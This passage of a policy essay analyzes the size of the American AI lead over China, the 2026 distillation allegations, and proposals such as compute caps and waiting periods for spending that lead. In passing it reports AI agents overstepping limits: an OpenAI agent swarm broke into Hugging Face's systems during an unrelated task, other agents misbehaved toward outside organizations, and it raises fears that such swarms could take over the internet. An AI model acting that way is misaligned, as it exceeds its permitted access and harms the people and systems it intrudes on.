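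Staff moves between the two countries probably help the United States more than China. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Published work flows both ways. American developers read Chinese papers, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models.

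### The distillation allegations of 2026

A developer that distills a stronger model can use it to write worked examples, clean training data or grade the answers of the developer's own model. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not to its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that distillation therefore gets around the defenses American companies have built to protect their weights.

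On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million interactions in six weeks.

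In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two launches (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Given that timing, Fable 5 is very unlikely to have been the foundation of Kimi K3. The timing doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because a developer can add distilled examples late in training. A developer could also have used older American models before that.

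The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models. Three weeks later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

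China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded. Four of the named companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. Beijing had made a similar charge against American companies in July, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

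Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it campaigns for the export controls that it says distillation undermines. But several American companies and agencies have reported similar activity, so large-scale distillation very probably happened. That doesn't show how much it improved the Chinese models.

### How much distillation contributes

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated how much training data Anthropic's figures imply. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the other two companies would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that all the worked examples behind DeepSeek-R1 came to 6.4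 billion tokens. Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies, and thought its effect would be hard to express as a change in the US-China lag.

Published experiments show that distillation can transfer a narrow skill with little compute. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI found that these models would otherwise have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match their results on a science test, and more than a hundred times as much on a mathematics test. A follower that distills may therefore look closer to the leader on popular benchmarks than it is across all tasks.

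Chris McGuire takes a stronger view in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, where he says distillers can recover much of an enormously expensive training process "at effectively no cost". That overstates the case, since the distiller still has to train its own model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how much compute the distiller has.

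*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that cutting off access to American models wouldn't hamper Chinese developers much. Distilled examples mainly give a model a start on hard problems. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute for those. Chinese companies could also pay experts at home to write examples, as American companies do. The author says Zyphra itself distills because doing so is much cheaper than hiring people.

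Distillation and reinforcement learning overlap more than the essay suggests, because a developer can use a stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude in this way. Good grading matters most on long tasks, such as rewriting a large program, where the result is hard to check.

Kimi K3 is a test case for the argument. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, concluded that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that it was clearly a factor but nowhere near the whole explanation, and noted that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend. A sudden gain from distilling Fable 5 should have put the score above the trend. But if Chinese companies have been distilling since late 2024, as the American agencies allege, the trend already includes some of the benefit.

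Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that no outsider has the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are also ambiguous. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, which could be because those skills are easy to distill or because the companies put their limited compute into the skills that sell.

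### Theft of methods and weights

Stealing algorithmic secrets closes only the part of a lead that comes from algorithms. Suppose the leader has 3.5 times the follower's compute and uses it twice as efficiently, giving it a sevenfold lead in effective compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the follower is about nine months behind. If it stole every method and trained a model with them, it would still be six months behind, because the leader would have more chips. Theft is a real risk. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

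Stealing weights is different because they are the finished product of the leader's compute, data and algorithms. A follower that copies the weights has the leader's model as soon as it can run them. The leader's lead in models then falls to zero, whether it was seven months or two years. The leader could still run more copies and train the next model sooner, but the follower could use the stolen model in its own research and continue training it.

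Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study that judged that frontier developers were not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that American companies had invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programs against insider threats. In October, Parrack still considered the problem unsolved and called the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival could take most of it overnight. The two assessments are compatible, because heavy spending can stop most thieves but still fail to stop an intelligence service.

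### What a pause costs

The starting assumption so far has been that a follower keeps its normal pace while the leader pauses. If it depends on the leader's work, it may slow down too. Let *L* be the lead in months, measured as a forward lag at the follower's normal pace. If the leader stops for *s* months and the follower advances at a fraction *f* of its normal pace, then

remaining lead = *L* − *f* × *s*.

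The table applies this to a six-month pause by a leader that starts seven months ahead.

| Follower's pace (*f*) | Months of lead lost | Months of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

If the leader slows to a fraction *p* of its normal pace instead of stopping, and the two normally advance equally fast, the leader loses (*f* − *p*) × *s* of its lead. Over six months, a leader at half pace would lose 1.5 months of its lead if the follower slowed to 0.75 of its normal pace, and nothing if the follower slowed to 0.5.

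The formula covers gradual catching up but not the theft of model weights. If the follower stole the leader's best model one month into the six-month pause and then continued at its normal pace, it would end the pause five months ahead, no matter how large the leader's original lead was.

### Whether a slower leader slows the follower

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. This implies that *f* in the formula is below 1. The opposing view is that Chinese developers make most of their own progress. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 was the first model to really challenge the belief that Chinese companies merely distill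 American models.

mtslive's *America First* notices a tension in the American debate. Some people say both that China depends on copying American models and that China would overtake the United States if American progress slowed. The post suggests measuring what share of each foreign model's capability comes from public American models, a figure that would help to estimate *f*. Nobody appears to have measured it.

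The larger estimates of what copying is worth don't show how much an American pause would slow China, because they also include the effect of access to chips, and a pause wouldn't stop chip smuggling. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing technology to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

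*f* would also probably change during a pause. The leader's existing models would still be available, so a follower seven months behind could keep distilling them. Suppose distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three (Epoch AI's rough estimate is several-fold) but stops helping once the follower matches the model it is copying. The follower would keep its normal pace for seven months, then stall for about five, the time it would need at 12-fold growth a year to make up the missing factor of three by itself. A six-month pause would therefore shorten the lead by six months, but a twelve-month pause would shorten it by only about seven.

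The stall might be shorter in practice, because a model can surpass the one it learned from. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model, which was once better than the larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled Opus well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view in September, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models.

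Companies also differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers need it more than those inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. A country's lag depends on its best model, so the relevant *f* is the one for the strong developer that slows down least. Therefore, for a pause of a few months, a value near 1 is a safer assumption than 0.5.

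A leader could lower *f* by withholding its new models from the public, since a follower needs access to a model to distill it. If the leader kept developing its models internally, withholding them would preserve the lead but would not pace AI development.

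## Proposals to spend a lead and what each assumes

The first proposals to spend a lead were also arguments for building one. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would leave a margin for safety. The United States could "cash in" part of it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He measured the lead in time, and argued that two years would leave room for this work but two months would not.

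In February 2025 Amodei gave the example of a country with a two-year lead that could spend six months of it on safety and still be 18 months ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by at most 14 months since 2023, which is less than the two-year lead in Amodei's example.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* (April 2025), the leading American company is only about two months ahead when it learns that it can't trust its best model. It goes back to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Two months would not normally be long enough for this, so in the scenario the US government makes up for the short lead by giving the company its American rivals' chips, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

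In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic set a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead, which it thought tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure. A quarter of that lead, the share spent in Amodei's example, would be three to six months.

### Amodei's essays of September and November 2026

By the autumn, Amodei wanted to slow down without waiting for a bigger lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an unrelated task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

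The essay proposes gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and using that time for alignment research. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from models that weak. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, the value of a month's lead depends on when a developer uses it.

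Amodei writes that the coordinated pacing in the September plan would gain time without giving up the American lead, since everyone would slow down. Coordination is the hard part, because Anthropic could take only the first of the plan's three steps alone, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The second step needs other companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third needs China's cooperation.

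*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for American legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic intended to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment.

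*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of that lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

Anthropic's delay mostly puts its own lead over competitors at risk, rather than the American lead over China. A country's lead depends on its best model, so if Anthropic pauses while OpenAI continues, the American lead shrinks by at most the gap between the two companies.

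Amodei's numbers are also consistent only if China slows down or the lead grows. An extra year or two is longer than a 6-to-12-month lead, and even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would only just cover it.

### Caps on research compute

The AI Futures Project would slow AI development by limiting its inputs. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A milder version would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety work that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Officials would then adjust those shares according to measured capabilities, and Lifland and colleagues suggest using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure them.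 The third option restricts which models a company may use in its research, and the fourth caps risk at a set level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a numerical cap for the second option. From January 2027, no company could use more than 15% of its compute to make models more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19%, which raises the share for customers to 51% and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research to 11%.

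They estimate that the 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research by AI accelerates rapidly, by about a year. This is plausible because going from 64% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the research compute, which by Greenblatt's equation is enough to make research about half as fast. If AI is doing much of the labor, the cap also reduces the number of AIs doing research, which slows it further.

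A year is longer than most estimates of the American lead. If China were seven months behind and kept its pace, a one-year American delay would put it five months ahead. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough for safety, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's clearest order of preference. It says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while the US government tries to slow China down. That fallback would spend almost the entire lead, whatever its size, keeping only enough to stay in front.

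### Spending compute instead of months

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow AI development because its real advantage is its roughly 9-to-1 lead in compute, not the few months by which its models are ahead. A country that delays for a month can't get that month of its lead back, but a company that slows its research keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers or study safety, then return them to research later.

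The proposal would set American research compute either just high enough to match China's research speed or at about twice China's research compute, which would extend the lead. The remaining American compute would go to safety, security and running more AI across the economy and the armed forces.

Parrack adds that pacing might not slow development at all. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and had to notify more than 100 organizations that its agents had misbehaved. A more careful company might have avoided some of this, but one company's setbacks don't show that careful developers are generally as fast as reckless ones.

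The case for matching China's compute is weaker when applied to individual companies. Under a 15% cap, a leading American developer with Parrack's 3.5-to-1 advantage would have 0.53 units of compute for research. A Chinese developer that used half of its one unit of compute for research would have 0.5, about the same. But American developers have had far more research compute than that, and the lag has not clearly grown over the years, in part because followers can copy. With equal compute and continued copying, the Chinese developer would probably catch up.

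Parrack also considers that China might pool its chips while the United States can't, and that export controls might fail. Either would weaken the plan more than misjudging the lag in months would, because the plan depends on the ratio of compute.

The table sets the proposals of autumn 2026 side by side.

| Proposal | Lead it assumes | How much it spends | What the spending is for |
|---|---|---|---|
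| Amodei, September | An American lead that coordination would preserve | None, if rivals also slow down | One or two years of alignment research |
| Amodei, November: Anthropic's own delay | 6–12 months over Chinese models | At least six weeks, once | Security of the weights and alignment |
| Larsen and Dean: 15% cap | Time, with no fixed size | About a year | Reaching a more durable policy |
| Lifland: fallback if talks fail | Far less than the many years needed | All but a margin | Postponing dangerous AI |
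| Parrack | 9 to 1 in compute | Compute not needed to match or double China's research | Safety, security and wider use of AI |

### Why six weeks can cost two days

Postponing an activity by six weeks delays a level of capability by less than six weeks. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modeling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even so, more than nine-tenths of the pretraining delay does not carry over to capabilities.

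Most of it disappears because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing models could keep looking for better algorithms and data through November and December. The January run can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. Companies also train new frontier models repeatedly, and starting one late need not delay all the others by the same amount.

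Lifland presents the result as a reason not to expect much from the pause. Someone more worried about China could read it in the pause's favor, because Anthropic got six extra weeks to secure its systems before a more powerful model existed and gave up perhaps 1% or 2% of a six-month lead. But the estimate covers only the postponed run. It leaves out the effect on the lead of moving 100 people off frontier research, which could easily be larger.

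### How a waiting period works

Amodei's November essay also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly better model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version. Unlike the pretraining delay, such a rule can postpone some milestones by more than the wait itself.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a rule could operate. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights of a model. For a fixed number of days after that, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer may use the model internally only for safety testing. It may, however, keep training the model. annawang decided against blocking training as well, partly because that would create an "algorithmic overhang", in which improvements pile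 up during the wait and the next run uses them all at once. The same effect helps explain why Anthropic's delay to pretraining cost so little.

A waiting period slows research because AI does much of it, and a company that can't use its newest model has to work with an older one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated 14-day and 60-day waits using the AI Futures Project's latest model of an AI takeoff. In the simulation, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. They consider the effect small, and explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

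An invented example shows how a 60-day wait can delay progress by more than 60 days. Suppose each new model takes as much research as people could do in 12 months without AI, and each doubles the speed of research again. If a company has just finished a model that doubles the unaided speed, its next three models take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 10.5 months in all.

If the company must wait two months before using each new model, it loses one month per wait, because it keeps working with the previous model at half the new model's speed. The three new models then take 7, 4 and 2.5 months, or 13.5 months in total. The two-month rule therefore causes a three-month delay over three models. At the same rate, a 60-day wait would add up to a 120-day delay after about four models.

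The 14-day wait adds 2.6 days of delay for each day of waiting, while the 60-day wait adds 2.1. The longer wait may add less per day because, late in a takeoff, new models arrive so quickly that one is ready before the wait for the last has ended. In the invented example, the fourth new model would take 0.75 months without the rule and 1.5 months with it, so a two-month wait would add only three weeks.

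Lifland gives results from the same group's modeling for earlier milestones. The table combines the estimates.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
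| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The delay grows with the distance to the milestone because the company has to go through more waiting periods. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies apply the rule throughout the takeoff. Lifland generously assumes that a 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

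The compute cap has the largest effect because it slows research directly, whichever model does the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows progress at once, while a waiting period does little until AI contributes heavily to research.

### How far to trust the delay estimates

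The two sets of estimates for waiting periods are consistent, but they are not independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's work. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted one of the group's models and changed how fast AI gets better at judging whether an experimental result will hold up in real use. That judgment is hard to train because nobody can check the answers quickly. In ronbodkin's version, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the AI Futures Project's assumption.

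That one assumption moves the date by 20 months, about five times as far as a 60-day wait does. This alone doesn't show that the wait would have a different effect in ronbodkin's version. But if AI improves slowly at the judgment needed for research, an older model is a smaller handicap, so a rule that forces companies to use one would presumably slow them less.

These figures all compare a leader that slows down with the same leader at full speed. Estimating how much of its lead a country would lose also requires an assumption about the follower. If Chinese developers kept their normal pace, a delay of 126 days would leave about two months of a six-month lead, or eight months of a 12-month lead.

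A long wait could also leave the leader's researchers with worse tools than the follower's. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Under that rule, a Chinese developer seven months behind could do its research with a model equal to the American frontier of seven months ago, while American companies would be limited to their models from at least nine months ago. The American companies would have to make up for their weaker models with more compute.

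Publishing a model during the wait raises a similar problem. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. The rule would also stop companies from keeping their best systems to themselves. But it would give Chinese developers three months to use an American model for research before its own developer could. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to help with frontier AI research for this reason. Refusals would help, though a follower could still train on the model's answers to ordinary questions.

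### The objection that slowing down helps China

Many critics think any American slowdown would give the lead away. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made this argument within days of Amodei's September essay. Sacks had already warned that "every month counts" when arguing against an approval agency.

The argument is strong against a long stop by one country, and most people who favor pacing accept at least part of it. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that halting progress and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht distinguishes this from pacing, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it as risks change, but complains that nobody has defined how pacing would work. Opponents therefore attack proposals that few supporters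 endorse, and the benefits that supporters promise may not follow from their mechanisms.

The objection is much weaker against the smaller measures. A delay of two or three days can't put China ahead if the United States leads by six months. Even a 60-day waiting period would leave the United States ahead, if Amodei is right about the size of the lead and the AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay is roughly right. But if the lead were two or three months, as Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated in October, the same rule would put China ahead.

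A separate question is how much falling behind for a while would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. It is unclear how a slightly better model would produce military dominance, or why it should matter more than factories, energy and engineers. The United States would lose little by spending a lead of a few months if that lead is worth little. But if AI research is about to accelerate itself, a few months could be worth a great deal, because the same gap in time would mean a far larger gap in capability.

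### The objection that the lead is too short

Other critics support slowing down but think the lead is too short for it. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter. The AI Futures Project doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. An international agreement is therefore probably necessary, because the length of the lead would then no longer limit how long the leader can wait.

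Gould and Bostock argue more narrowly that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain a year or two, and they leave open whether that would be enough. Their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI research to become fully automated in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it substantially, and a two-month postponement doesn't change that outlook much.

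The proposals disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and no measure of the lead can settle that. Amodei thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If safety research makes steady progress, even a few extra months are worthwhile. If it needs a breakthrough that is many years away, a few months mainly help by giving governments time to negotiate, which is how Larsen and Dean would use them.

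It is uncertain whether China would negotiate. Amodei's September essay called for coordination, but it also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. These controls are meant to protect the lead while the United States slows down, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Later that month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not limit research, but the two governments could build on it.

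## How uncertainty about the lead affects the decision to spend it

Suppose the American government is considering a six-month pause in frontier AI development, and China has not agreed to join. Published figures for the American lead range from two months to eight. The table shows how much of the lead would remain after the pause if Chinese developers kept their normal pace, and if they slowed to half that pace because they had fewer new American models to copy. A negative number means China would be ahead when the pause ended.

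| Published figure for the lead | Months left if China keeps its pace | Months left if China slows by half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (DeepSeek's own test results) | −4 | −1 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, open-weight models) | −2 | 1 |
| 6 months (Sullivan) | 0 | 3 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI, average since 2023) | 1 | 4 |
| 8 months (CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 2 | 5 |

If China kept its normal pace during the pause, it would overtake the United States on two of the five figures for the American lead and draw level on a third. At half that pace, it would overtake only on the lowest figure. The choice between these assumptions changes the remaining lead by three months in every row, half the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures. Normal pace is the safer assumption for a pause this short, because Chinese developers could go on copying existing American models.

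Most of these figures are backward lags, but the result of a pause depends on the forward lag. For Kimi K3, the forward lag was about two months longer than the backward lag. A similar correction would improve every row but would not narrow the spread.

The government could instead start from the lead it wants to keep. If it wants to keep at least one month and assumes that China does not slow down, it can pause for one month under the lowest estimate of its lead and for seven months under the highest. It could also pause for one month and renew the pause only while China remains far enough behind. A wrong estimate would then do much less harm, but only if someone could tell each month how far behind China was.

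### Error and ambiguity

The five figures measure different quantities, so their average of 5.4 months is not a sound basis for planning. One describes a single model on tests that its developer chose, another describes open-weight models over five months, and another is a former official's judgment.

Only part of the disagreement is statistical error, which testing on more questions reduces. If a model can answer half of a large pool of questions, its score on a random sample of *n* questions has a standard error of 50/√*n* percentage points. That is about 9 points with 30 questions and 0.9 points with 3,000.

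Testing on more tasks does not reduce ambiguity. CAISI found that V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points at fixing reported bugs and by 34 points at rewriting whole programs. With a thousand times as many tasks of each kind, CAISI would know both gaps almost exactly, but they would probably still be very different, so someone has to decide which kind of work the policy is about. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". CEPA prefers revenue and market share, which would be little help in planning a pause.

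Unreleased models are a separate problem. How good they are is a matter of fact, but more tests of public models will not reveal it. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec makes this point in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, saying the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### Decisions that go wrong

A rule for spending a lead needs a condition for when to stop. As Bauschard describes it, Amodei's September essay allows democracies to slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Published figures for that lead range from two to eight months. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model in one ranking based on human votes but far behind in government tests of hacking ability. A government that had promised to resume development once China caught up would have had to resume under the first measure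 but not under the second.

People also use the same evidence to defend opposite policies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri sees this as a reason to regulate, because deregulation gives up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. By contrast, David Sacks said in January 2025, according to Transformer, that DeepSeek's R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

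Both sides of the argument over chip exports warn that China is catching up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* (Combs, 2025) reports that he had just failed to win permission to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips there. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in July 2026 that Chinese companies were closing the gap, but blamed distillation and asked for tighter export controls. A shrinking lead could mean that the controls don't work or that they have too many holes, and the size of the lead does not show which.

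Another mistake is to measure a lead in one unit and spend it in another. If Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, an official who subtracted six weeks from the American lead would overstate the loss by a factor of at least 14. With chips, the mistake can also lead to an underestimate. IFP estimates that tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold but add only several months to the lead in models. Someone who looked only at the months would miss most of the change. RAND explains that export controls affect a country's total supply of compute more than any single training run, so a strong Chinese model does not prove that the controls have failed.

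Finally, two rivals can both be right to believe they are behind, if each trails on a different measure. China trails in chips and frontier models, but *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) says China may be years ahead in putting AI to use across its economy.

There is some evidence that feeling behind makes people take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more, but it raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback.

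The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and a player's odds of choosing it nearly doubled after the opponent had done so. The finding about the opponent's choice is firmer, because being ahead made players more careful only in some circumstances, and that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

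### Whether ambiguity favors racing

History offers some support for the claim that a country unsure of its lead will race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that the United States put speed ahead of safety in building the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail.

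The missile gap is a similar case. In the late 1950s, American experts thought the Soviet Union could use its supposed lead to blackmail the world (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). According to a CIA history (1975), estimates from late 1959 were the first to forecast realistically when Soviet missiles would enter service. Those estimates also shifted the emphasis of the count from missiles to launchers, which mattered more militarily. The intelligence agencies kept arguing about the size of the Soviet program.

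Formal models give a more mixed answer. In the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states each choose a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus *s*, and its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*)),

where *d* is its lead in performance and *m* is how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

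Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8, winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth nothing. Each state's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. If one state cuts its safety to 0.6, it gains a performance lead of 0.2. When *m* is 2, the cut raises its chance of winning to only 60% and lowers its payoff to 0.36. When *m* is 20, the cut raises its chance of winning to 98% and its payoff to 0.59. But if its rival were more capable by a full unit, the same cut would leave its chance of winning near zero when *m* is 20.

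Accurate information can make a race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, or more dangerous, because states that learn they are close cut back on safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive. People who think a lead of a few weeks could be decisive therefore have the least reason to want an exact figure published.

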